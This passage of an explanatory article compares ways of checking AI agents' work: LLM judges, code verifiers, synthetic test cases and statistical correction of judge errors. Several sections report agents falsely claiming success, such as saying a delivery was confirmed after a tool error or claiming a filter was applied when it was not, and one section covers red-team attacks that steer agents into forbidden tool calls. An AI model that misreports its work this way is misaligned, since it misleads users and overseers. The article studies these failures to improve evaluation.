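The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source library by Dev and colleagues, combines most of these edits. It loads existing examples into a common format, generates edited versions and checks them. It then runs the judge on the results and calculates how often the verdicts match the expected ones. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview* lists a separate mode for yes-or-no criteria applied to agent transcripts.

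In that mode, a planning model reads the transcript and the criteria and proposes edits to particular messages. An editing model makes the edits one at a time, while a summarising model keeps track of the changed conversation so that each edit fits the earlier ones. Another model can check that the finished transcript deserves the intended verdict, and a person can then accept, change or reject it. One test uses this procedure to make transcripts violate the criteria, and another uses it to keep or make transcripts acceptable so that false alarms can be measured.

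Dev and colleagues applied both tests to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that take an agent several steps to carry out. They sampled 16 transcripts across eight categories of harm. A person reviewed the generated versions before any judge received them.

| Judge | Broken transcripts flagged (of 16) | Acceptable transcripts cleared (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
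| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |

Opus missed more violations than the others, and Gemini raised more false alarms. Both were 81% accurate overall, so the separate columns are more useful for choosing a judge. The best combination of three judges did no better than GPT-4o alone. With 16 cases per column, the 95% interval is about 64% to 97% for a sensitivity of 14/16 and 44% to 86% for 11/16. These figures can help identify a weakness to investigate, but they aren't precise enough to rank the judges. Newer models have since replaced all four.

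For plain-text responses, Dev and colleagues took ten samples each from FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety, and HarmBench, a benchmark on harmful content. The table gives the average scores of four judges, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Opus.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, repeated | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Extra blank lines | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| Stray spaces | 82.5% | 55.0% |
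| Indented lines | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Flipped verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout damage reliability more than changes in wording, with FORTRESS as an exception. The HarmBench column fits that conclusion, but its first row weakens it because the judges scored only 68% on unedited text. Part of the shortfall on the layout tests therefore has nothing to do with layout, since a judge that disagrees with the original label will usually disagree with it on the indented version too. To isolate the effect of an edit, the shop should compare the judge's verdict on the rewrite with its verdict on the original, and run the original several times to see how much the verdict varies without an edit.

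The 50% on flipped FORTRESS responses is also hard to interpret, because either the judges missed half the reversals or some of the rewrites didn't reverse the verdict. GPT-4o mini wrote the rewrites and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, but when Gemini raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own work. A person looked at the results and accepted them without edits.

### Boundary cases and the loop that finds them

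Most planted faults are clear once someone points them out, but a boundary case lies close to the line the definition draws. Its author writes it to defeat the current prompt. Version 2 of the manager's prompt accepts a result that reports something as scheduled and rejects one that reports it as pending. A boundary case might therefore contain the result "courier slot reserved, awaiting confirmation" and the reply "A courier will collect the kettle tomorrow". The prompt doesn't settle whether a reserved slot is scheduled or pending, and testing this case exposes the gap before it affects a customer.

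Levi, Brosh and Friedmann (2024), in *Intent-based Prompt Calibration*, automated the search for such cases. Their method starts from a short description of the task, a first prompt $p_0$ and, optionally, a few real examples. Let $D$ be the growing set of labelled cases. Round $t$ then runs as follows:

1. A generator model writes a batch of varied cases that $p_t$ is likely to get wrong, with equal numbers intended for each verdict. After the first round it also sees earlier failures and some realistic examples, whose style and length it must imitate.
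2. A person, or a model standing in for one, labels the batch and adds it to $D$.
3. The program runs $p_t$ on $D$ and records its accuracy, its confusion matrix and the cases it got wrong.
4. An analyser model groups the errors and summarises them in under 200 tokens.
5. A third model reads the summary, along with recent prompts and their scores, and writes $p_{t+1}$.
6. The loop stops when the score has not improved for several rounds or the budget runs out.

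Whoever does step 2 decides the label, regardless of the verdict the generator intended. For the courier slot, that would be the manager. The method reduces the work of finding hard cases, but someone still has to label them. The accuracy in step 3 is a poor guide to accuracy on live conversations, since the program fills $D$ with cases chosen to defeat the prompt.

Levi and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, with questions such as whether a review contains a spoiler. The test reviews were real, with equal numbers for each answer. The ablation below removes one component at a time and gives accuracy on the spoiler question after 50 training samples.

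| Version | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.4% | 72.6% |
| Without round-by-round generation | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Without synthetic cases | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Without the analyser | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Synthetic cases helped both models. Generating them round by round added 5.6 points for GPT-3.5 but only 1.1 for GPT-4 Turbo, which is less than the reported spread of its results. For the stronger model, the written summary of errors mattered most. The "true" labels came from GPT-4 Turbo with a detailed prompt that simulated one user's preferences, so the experiment shows that the loop can recover rules from another prompt's verdicts. A person's labels would be a less stable target if their criteria drifted while labelling.

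Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, use a related loop for agents. Their judge, which they call a guard, reads one proposed tool call and a written policy. Each round retrains the guard instead of rewriting its prompt. An attacking model draws on an archive of strategies to write requests meant to lead an agent into forbidden calls. The next round's training examples include violations the guard missed and acceptable calls it blocked. Over ten rounds, the share of attack episodes in which a violation got through fell from 19.6% to 8.2% on their main test set. The share of harmless episodes in which the guard blocked something rose from 3.6% to 7.5%.

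In a control run, Shang and colleagues kept the archive of strategies fixed but still trained the guard on new cases and its own errors. The two figures were then 10.8% and 6.7%. The guard trained with the updated archive stopped 15 attacks that got past the control guard, but the control guard had flagged 13 of those for verification without blocking them. The advantage disappeared when every flag counted as a block. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on new cases and the guard's own errors, and little came from inventing new attacks.

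### When the generated case has the wrong label

A generator often fails to produce the case its instructions describe. In the AgentHarm tests, a person had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to break the criteria, compared with 2 of the 16 that were supposed to satisfy them. Dev and colleagues attribute most of the difference to safety training, which made GPT-4o less likely to write the violations.

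*EDGEGEN* (2026) generates difficult tasks for agents, and assertions that a judge checks afterwards. Its human study includes ten runs on the ToolSandbox benchmark that the judge had marked as complete successes, of which only four were. The judge erred on two of the others. In the remaining four, the generated test was at fault, because its assertions were wrong or too loose, or the task omitted details the agent needed.

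Wrong labels distort the measured error rates. Let $e$ be the share of supposedly faulty cases that contain no fault. Then

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = (1-e)\,Se + e\,(1-Sp).$$

The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, but with $e = 0.10$ its sensitivity would appear to be only 0.81. If the manager then revised the prompt to catch the "faults" the judge seemed to miss, it would raise more false alarms.

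The obvious remedy is to have a person read every case, which is quicker than searching real conversations because the reader knows which sentence changed. But a reader who knows the intended verdict may accept it, as Carter may have accepted the judge's critiques at Honeycomb. Shang and colleagues had someone review 100 finished test episodes without seeing the labels, and 98 of the reviewer's verdicts matched them. All 100 episodes had already passed an automated check and an earlier human review, so they were probably clearer than average. *SpecAlign* (2026) also reports high agreement when people independently checked its generated examples of compliance and violation.

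Agreement is lower where cases are harder or criteria vaguer. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) built 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, some of which deliberately mixed good and bad qualities, such as a factually wrong answer in a natural style. For the shop, the equivalent would be a warm, well-organised reply that names an invented courier. Labels from a second round of annotation on 50 conversations agreed with the built-in labels at an average kappa of 0.69. Most of the criteria were graded scales, which may account for part of the disagreement. On the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, their judge reached a kappa of 0.64 against the built-in labels. Because those labels are uncertain, some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

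A second model can filter cases far more cheaply than a person. *SynAE* (2026) compares a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with human annotators on whether 100 synthetic tool-use samples were correct. The model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) was 0.86 and its kappa was 0.61, and the paper concludes that the model is a reliable default check where no rule-based one exists. The two figures imply that the model and the annotators disagreed on about 18 of the 100 samples. A filter with that error rate would let through many bad cases and discard many good ones.

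The filtering model may discard the valid cases that matter most. Suppose the generator plants the promise "we're fast-tracking your refund", but the filtering model doesn't classify it as a promise and rejects the case as a failed attempt. If the judge runs on a similar model, it would probably have missed the same promise, but the case is no longer in the test set, so the judge's measured sensitivity goes up.

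A model's labels can be one-sided. For their training records, Shang and colleagues labelled 3,311 tool calls twice, once with Claude Sonnet 5 and once with a program that checks encoded policy rules. The program found 1,095 violations, and Sonnet labelled 180 of them compliant. Of the 1,941 calls that the program labelled compliant, Sonnet labelled only 11 as violations. Nobody has settled all these disagreements, so some may be the program's mistakes. Still, filtering these cases with Sonnet alone would have lost about 16% of the violations that the program found.

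One benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) has this circularity. People labelled 15 of the benchmark's 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. The paper concedes that most of the benchmark therefore measures agreement with a model, a practice the paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

Code can assign the label without relying on anyone's interpretation. Shang and colleagues' program labels the call that the agent actually made, regardless of what the scenario was designed to produce. About half of their starting scenarios were meant to lead to a violation, but only a third of the calls in the final training set were labelled as violations. Filtering may explain part of the gap. For the shop, a program could pick runs in which the agent never called the courier tool and add "A courier will collect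 your parcel tomorrow" to the replies. It would also have to skip any run in which a tool result quoted a policy that guarantees collection.

The drawback is that the test is narrower. The program couldn't decide 275 of Shang and colleagues' 3,311 training records. For their test sets they began with 2,160 candidate episodes, of which 1,517 passed the program's strict checks and 1,374 remained after human review and balancing. A judge's score on such a set covers only violations that code can recognise. The shop's test would have the same limit, and a program that can tell when a courier was promised but not booked could check live conversations for that fault directly, without a judge.

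## The case for checking with code wherever possible

If a program can detect that an agent promised a courier but never booked one, a language model isn't needed to judge it. The program returns the same verdict every time, costs almost nothing to run, and isn't swayed by how confident the agent's reply sounds. The third position is therefore that code should check everything it can, and a model should judge only the rest.

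A program can answer the question "Was the eligibility check called before the refund?" by finding the refund in the tool calls and looking for an earlier eligibility check. Someone must first specify that the check has to concern the same order and return "eligible", and that a refund call that returned an error doesn't count. After that, the question requires no interpretation. The shop's judge raised 38 false alarms in 1,000 trajectories, while a correct rule raises none, whatever the base rate.

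"Was the promise supported?" is harder to check with code because the answer depends on interpreting the agent's wording, so this question is left to the model. The agent may write "someone will pop round for it in the morning", which contains neither "courier" nor "collect", and a program would have to connect that sentence with the missing booking. It would also have to recognise that "we hope to sort this out soon" is not a promise.

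### Application state against screenshots

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of checker on the same runs. Its agents operate 33 desktop applications, such as browsers and office software, by looking at the screen and clicking. For each application, a coding agent wrote a verifier, a set of small commands that read the application's state from saved files, settings databases or debugging interfaces. People, the verifiers and a language-model judge then assessed 120 finished runs, with the verifiers and the judge using the same checklist for each task. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to pick the steps most likely to contain evidence, examined the screenshots from those steps, and could request more.

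The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 runs, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on single checklist items, where the verifier matched 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. But a task has about seven items on average, and one wrong item can reverse the task's verdict.

Wei and colleagues attribute the judge's errors to what screenshots fail to show. When an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or formats the wrong selection, the screen looks almost right. In a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled out of view. The verifier reads the cell or the file itself. Because the judge and the verifier see different evidence, the experiment can't show how a judge would do if it could open the spreadsheet.

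The choice of tasks also favoured checking with code. The team left out 17 generated tasks because they included requirements that code couldn't check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

The verifier's code had errors at first. Before the comparison, the team ran 450 easy practice tasks and had a language model assess each result alongside the verifier. The two disagreed on at least one item in 159 tasks, and the verifier was at fault in 76 of those. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76. The repairs raised the verifier's agreement with people on the 120 runs from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without them, it would have matched people on about 102 runs, only seven more than the judge. Most of its final lead therefore came from fixing errors that the team found by comparing it with a language model.

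### Rules about order, and a kappa of 0.09

Many rules for agents concern the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, offer a language for writing such rules, based on linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. In standard notation, the shop's refund rule is

$$(\neg\,\text{refund})\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{eligibility check},$$

where $\mathsf{W}$ means "unless and until": no refund happens before an eligibility check has happened. One of their own examples is $\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$, which requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some later point.

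A program can apply the refund rule while the agent is still running and block a refund call made without a check, because no later step can correct it. The program can't confirm a violation of the citation rule until the run ends, because the agent might still cite. In trials with seven models, Elkoussy and Perez blocked each offending call with a warning but let it through if the agent insisted, and five of the models followed their procedures better. But blocking can also make results worse. A stricter version that ended the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four models, which lost the chance to recover.

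They also wrote a rule, close to the promise question, that requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool result. They applied it to 1,917 runs in which models answered questions about where a function or class is defined in a Python project. They then asked a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whether the record supported every claim in the answer. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

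Both figures can be true because each checker called most answers unsupported. The rule found 20.9% of answers supported and the judge 6.4%. At those rates, chance alone would make them agree on

$$0.209 \times 0.064 + 0.791 \times 0.936 \approx 75.4\%$$

of runs. The actual agreement is about two points higher, out of nearly 25 that were available, which gives the kappa of 0.09. The published percentages also fix the four cells of the table, shown here per 1,000 runs and rounded.

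| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: supported | 25 | 184 | 209 |
| Rule: unsupported | 39 | 752 | 791 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Only 25 of the 64 answers the judge accepted also satisfy the rule, so the two checkers mostly accept different answers. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient for support, but if it did, almost all 64 would satisfy the rule.

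Some of the disagreement between the rule and the judge is easy to explain. An agent that refuses to answer names no file, so it satisfies the rule automatically, and Elkoussy and Perez report that many of the "supported" answers from the larger models were refusals. An answer that names the wrong file also passes if that file appeared in some listing. The rule can also reject an answer that the judge could reasonably accept, such as when an agent joins a folder name from one result to a file name from another and the full path appears in neither. Nobody labelled these runs by hand for support, so the kappa shows that the checkers measure different things but not which one is closer to the truth.

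A similar rule at the shop would require every amount and date in a reply to appear in a tool result. It would catch an invented "£60" but pass "we'll collect the kettle from your door", which contains neither an amount nor a date.

### Splitting one question between a model and a program

The promise question can be divided further. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a model breaks a requirement into small facts about the run, each of which it can settle by looking at one part of the record. A program extracts prices, dates and other structured fields directly, and the model supplies the facts that depend on understanding text. The model also writes the rules that connect the facts, in a formal language called Dafny. A solver, software that determines whether logical formulas hold, then applies the rules to the facts to reach a verdict.

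In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget. The date rule reads

$$\text{has flight} \Rightarrow \text{check-in} \ge \text{arrival},$$

and it fails, because 15 March is before 16 March. A judge reading the whole record in one go might have missed the one-day gap.

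The example also contains an error that the solver cannot detect. The user asked for the hotel to start *on* the arrival day, but the formula also accepts any later day. A hotel booking from 18 March would pass, even though it would leave the traveller without a hotel for two nights. The solver guarantees only that the facts satisfy the formula. Zhou and colleagues trace most of their remaining errors to the two steps the model performs, breaking up the requirement and extracting the facts.

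The table shows the method's average accuracy across seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 judging their runs.

| Benchmark | Direct question | Model writes Python checks | Facts and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Deliveries, bookings and travel | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The lead over Python more likely comes from dividing the judgment into small factual questions than from mathematical proof, which Zhou and colleagues credit. A proof can cover every possible input, while a script covers only the cases it runs on, but a judge has to assess only one finished run. Python and a solver will agree on whether 750 is less than 800. The gain is also smallest on bookings and deliveries, where a solver should help most because the tasks involve budgets and dates. Another difference is that the solver works only from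 the agent's actions and their results, so a persuasive explanation has less influence. This would help most with fabricated results.

These percentages measure agreement with labels from three frontier models. Each model assessed every run three times, and the majority verdict became the label. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge.

For the shop, a model could list each promise in the reply and name the tool result that is supposed to support it. A program would then read that result's status field and accept "scheduled" or "done" but not "pending". This check would replace the sentence the manager added after the blender lid case, and it would treat every pending request the same way. The model would still have to find each promise, because the program can't check one that isn't on the list.

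*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separates the checks done by code from those done by judges more sharply. It tests the language model inside a telephone agent on 490 simulated calls. In its opening example, a caller wants to move a delivery. The agent sends a garbled tracking number to the scheduling tool before she has agreed to the new date, receives an error, and tells her that everything is confirmed. Code catches the wrong number by comparing the agent's tool calls with the expected ones, including which tools are called, with what values, how often and in what order. A judge checks the call for other faults, such as acting without the caller's consent or making claims that don't match the tool results. A second judge rates the conversation without being given the task.

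The first judge also receives the program's findings, which it can't change. Mishra and colleagues remove the program's verdicts so that the judge can't simply repeat them. Code then checks the judge's answer. Every judgment that applies to the call must cite a message or tool event that exists, and any claimed breach of the agent's instructions must quote them word for word. A judge that breaks these requirements gets one more attempt. The procedure prevents invented evidence, though the judge can still misread a real message.

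The two halves of the task score rank the models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol came fifth of seven on the actions that code checked and first on the criteria that the judge assessed. Either the judge measured something that the action checks don't cover, or it favoured that model's style, and only human labels could show which. Mishra and colleagues have no blinded human ratings yet. They tested the action checker and the judge by planting faults in four pairs of calls, and obtained all 36 expected labels, including the correct verdict on an invented success. Four pairs can show that the judge responds to such a fault, but they are too few to give a good estimate of its error rate over 490 calls.

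### Correct runs that code rejects

The strongest evidence against relying on code comes from web agents. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs from five benchmarks as successful or not, then compared those labels with the results from the benchmarks' own rules and from 12 language-model judges. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, and the rule marked the run as a failure because it accepted only the name alone.

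Lù and colleagues treat success as the positive result, so their figures are easiest to compare per 100 runs that the experts considered successful. The rules pass 56 of those runs and also wrongly pass about 11 failed runs. The best judge by their main measure, based on GPT-4o, passes 83 of the successful runs but also about 36 failed ones. The rules therefore reject far more successful runs, but the judge misses more than three times as many failures.

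Which error is worse depends on the use. Someone collecting successful runs to train an agent would probably prefer the rules, which discard good runs but admit fewer bad ones. In a benchmark that reports success rates, the rules can misrank agents because they don't reject the same share of good runs from each one. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, experts put the success rate of a GPT-4o agent at 42.3% and that of a Qwen2.5-VL agent at 33.3%. The rules gave 25.6% and 29.5%, reversing the order. The GPT-4o judge gave 50.0% and 52.6%, so replacing the rules with that judge wouldn't have corrected the ranking.

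The Acadia rule failed because its author used exact matching for a question about the meaning of a sentence. A defender of code would call that a misuse, with some justification, since under the third position a model should answer such questions. But people often discover that a question depends on meaning only after a rule has rejected good runs for months. They would find out sooner by reading a sample of the rejected runs.

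### Four evaluators on the same conversations

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) makes a comparison closer to the shop's situation, using agents run through 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a retailer. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a stored correct answer. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini instead read the conversation and the tool calls. The two agreed on only 56.2% of the conversations, although the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when run twice.

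The judge cleared 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's scoring failed, which accounts for almost all the disagreement. It flagged only 95 conversations in total. Given these counts, chance alone would produce 53% agreement, so kappa is about 0.07, slightly lower than in the comparison by Elkoussy and Perez.

Im added two more evaluators. One was the same judge with the company's policy document in its prompt. The other was a program that checks whether the agent changed the database when, and only when, the task called for it. It detects, for example, an agent that cancels a booking when the policy required it to refuse. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They found 53 in which the agent was wrong to change the data or to leave it alone, including 11 forbidden changes, and 55 that were correct in every respect. The judges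 in the table read the full conversations.

| Evaluator | Wrong decisions flagged (of 53) | Forbidden changes flagged (of 11) | Correct conversations flagged (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 to 9 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 6 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 51 | 11 | 40 |
| Two-fact program | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 40 | 11 | 9 |

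The program's perfect score on forbidden changes is weak evidence of its accuracy, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if it contained a change that the benchmark didn't expect, which is what the program tests for. The judges' results are more informative. The weaker model cleared nearly every forbidden change, with or without the policy. The stronger model cleared six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also flagged 40 of the 55 correct conversations, which is too many false alarms for anyone to work through.

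The program, too, missed many of the wrong decisions (29 of 53). In 25 of those 29, the agent was supposed to change the data and did, but it made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The benchmark's scoring did better, but it requires the correct final database for every conversation, which a live service doesn't have.

Even the two-fact program has to determine whether a change was due. Im suggests specifying that in advance for each type of request, but this may not be enough. In his own example, the airline allows some cancellations and forbids others, so the type of request doesn't determine whether a change was due. The shop would have to write its refund conditions as rules that code can check against the order record. Even when the conditions are clear, such as "within 30 days and unused", the date can be checked this way, but "unused" is much harder to check.

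A rule that called every conversation compliant with the policy as a whole would have agreed with the human labels in an estimated 68.8% of cases, and none of the four main evaluators did better. The two annotators also had low agreement with each other, with a kappa of only 0.31 even after meeting to align their criteria. Writing more code won't help until people agree on what the policy requires.

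One judgment in the experiment clearly belonged in code. In some runs, a model had to approve each change before the agent could make it. The model rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The tool result gave the status at character 950, but the model received only the first 800 characters. A rule that reads the status field would have found the status.

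### Judges that look things up

A judge with tools is a middle option between a fixed program and a judge that only reads the record. It can open the spreadsheet, query the database or search the web before it answers. It can also decide what to inspect as it goes, so nobody has to write a separate verifier for every task.

*AJ-Bench* tests how much giving judges tools helps, using 516 runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web search tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions so that the judge can explore a copy of the system as the agent left it. Judges with tools had an average F1 score of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than that of judges that only read the record. The judges with tools ran on GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers chose partly for cost, so stronger models might do better.

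An F1 score of 0.72 is still modest. If half the runs are successful and success is the positive class, a judge that calls every run a success scores 0.67. The file and database tasks in *AJ-Bench* are roughly balanced like this. Many of them also come with a script that verifies the result, and running that script is better than relying on a judge. Giving a judge tools is most useful for tasks that no script covers or where scripts make mistakes. The researchers had to inspect every office-software run by hand because the existing scripts mislabelled some of them.

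A judge that looks things up can also end up answering a different question from the one it was asked. Suppose the agent promises a courier without booking one, and an employee notices an hour later and books it. A judge that searches the courier system that evening finds a collection booked for the next day and may pass the conversation. But the shop asked whether a tool result supported the promise when the agent made it, and none did. Restoring the system to its state at the end of the run avoids this problem, but this is harder to do for a live shop than for a benchmark.

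A more serious objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as support for it. A judge usually reads the agent's account before it looks anything up. If the agent has written that the courier is booked, the judge may search for a booking, find "collection requested", take that as confirmation and stop looking.

Judges tend to accept an agent's account. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent never managed to apply a search filter but claimed that it had, and the judge repeated the claim. These cases show that a judge's false belief may come from the agent's account. They don't show whether looking things up would correct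 it, because these judges had no tools. The judge that Wei and colleagues tested could request more screenshots and still differed from people on 25 of 120 runs. It chose which screenshots to request by reading the agent's reasoning, which could steer it away from mistakes the agent hadn't noticed. But the mistakes were also hard to see on the screen, so the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from confirmation bias.

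An experimenter could measure the bias directly by keeping the final system state the same and varying only the agent's closing message, so that the agent claims success in one version and admits doubt in the other. Any difference in the judge's verdicts would then come from the message. The experimenter could also record which files and tables the judge opened for each version.

The shop can reduce the risk by having a program choose the evidence. For every conversation, the program fetches the refund record and any courier booking as they stood when the agent replied, whatever the agent claimed. The judge receives these records with the reply, so it can't skip checking the booking system because the agent sounded sure. The judge still has to decide whether "collection requested" supports "a courier will collect it tomorrow", and any bias in how it reads that result would remain.

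## The case for correcting an imperfect judge

The shop's judge will still make mistakes, however carefully the shop selects the evidence. The fourth position is to accept these mistakes and correct for them, as statisticians have long done with imperfect tests. The manager can estimate what share of last month's conversations contained an unsupported promise, without knowing which ones did, by adjusting the judge's flag rate for its usual misses and false alarms.

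### From the flag rate to the true rate

Let $b$ be the unknown base rate and $f$ the share of conversations that the judge flags. Some flags fall on faulty conversations and some on sound ones, so

$$f = b \cdot Se + (1-b)(1-Sp) = (1-Sp) + b\,(Se+Sp-1).$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Regression can also adjust for a lenient judge, but this formula needs only two error rates. For the shop's judge, which flags 83 of 1,000 conversations, it gives

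$$b = \frac{0.083 + 0.96 - 1}{0.90 + 0.96 - 1} = \frac{0.043}{0.86} = 0.05.$$

The manager would report 5.0% instead of 8.3%, and she would be right.

The denominator, here 0.86, is called Youden's index, or $J$, and has the same form as paired discrimination. If $J$ is zero, the flag rate is the same whatever the base rate is. For this reason, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which applies the estimator to failure rates, assumes that the judge does better than random guessing.

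Raw flag rates are too high when faults are rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when faults are common. For the shop's judge, false alarms and misses cancel at a base rate of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10), or 29%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. By the same calculation, this judge's errors cancel at a true rate of 20%. The paper's correction changed rates of around 20% by less than a percentage point, and it changed raw rates between 5% and 8% the most.

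The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the manager believes the judge's specificity is 0.94 when it is really 0.96, her corrected estimate from the same 83 flags is 0.023/0.84, or 2.7%.

| Specificity assumed | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7.2% |
| 0.96 (true) | 5.0% |
| 0.94 | 2.7% |
| 0.91 | −0.9% |

The negative rate is impossible. It arises because the judge raised fewer flags in total than a specificity of 0.91 would produce in false alarms alone. A mistake about sensitivity does less harm when faults are rare. Assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 gives a rate of 5.7%. But the manager can't easily tell a specificity of 0.94 from one of 0.96, because the difference is only one false alarm among 50 labelled sound conversations.

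A judge that misses most faults causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of live transaction agents, and in its main batch of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct. For a judge that flags 10% of cases with a sensitivity of about 0.2, the paper calculates a true fault rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed specificity. This range is only an order of magnitude, partly because the paper measured sensitivity on patterns of defects rather than on single turns of conversation.

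Code can reduce how much depends on the correction. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within set boundaries while pursuing a goal. It counts the violations that a program can verify, a share $m$ of all runs, and corrects only the judge's flag rate $q$ on the rest:

$$m + (1-m)\,\frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

The error rates come from a pilot audit. *ScopeBench* presents the program's count and the uncorrected total as its main results, and uses the corrected figure only to show how much judge error could matter. The shop would be wise to do the same while its error rates are based on a few dozen labels.

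### An interval that includes the labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry the uncertainty about the error rates into the final interval. If the judge reads $n$ conversations, and the manager has measured its error rates on $m_1$ faulty and $m_0$ sound ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-b)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + b^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

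The first term accounts for random variation in which conversations the judge read. The other two account for random variation in the labelled cases used to estimate the judge's specificity and sensitivity.

Treating the shop's error rates as exact gives an estimate of 5.0%, plus or minus 2.0 points. If those rates were estimated from 100 faulty and 100 sound conversations, the margin grows to 4.7 points. Running the judge on a million more conversations would reduce it only to 4.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled conversations. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, chiefly by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled class. With that adjustment, the interval runs from 0% to 9.1%, so the agent might hardly ever invent a promise, or might do so nearly twice as often as the manager estimated.

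In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals built this way contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few base rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

The formula also determines which labels are worth collecting. In the shop's case the sound conversations matter far more than the faulty ones, because $(1-b)^2$ is 0.90 and $b^2$ is 0.0025. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample of about ten cases of each kind, estimating the error rates from it, and then dividing the remaining labels so that

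$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}\; m_1.$$

For the shop, this comes to seven sound conversations for every faulty one. Using 175 sound and 25 faulty conversations instead of 100 of each reduces the margin from 4.7 to 3.8 points. Husain and Shankar's advice to collect 30 to 50 cases of each verdict suits someone revising a prompt, who needs to see both kinds of error. For estimating a low rate, most of the effort should go into measuring how often the judge raises false alarms.

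But the manager could also leave out the judge and report the share of faults in 200 randomly chosen conversations that she labelled herself. Her margin would be about 3.0 points, smaller than with the correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to give a smaller margin than human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. Faults must also be neither very rare nor very common. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

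### Using a random labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference combines the labels and the verdicts without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The manager labels a random sample of $m$ conversations from the month she is measuring. For each one she subtracts the judge's verdict $v_j$ from her label $y_j$, with 1 for a fault or a flag and 0 otherwise. A false alarm gives −1, a miss gives +1 and a correct verdict gives 0. She then adds the average to the raw flag rate:

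$$\hat b = f + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - v_j).$$

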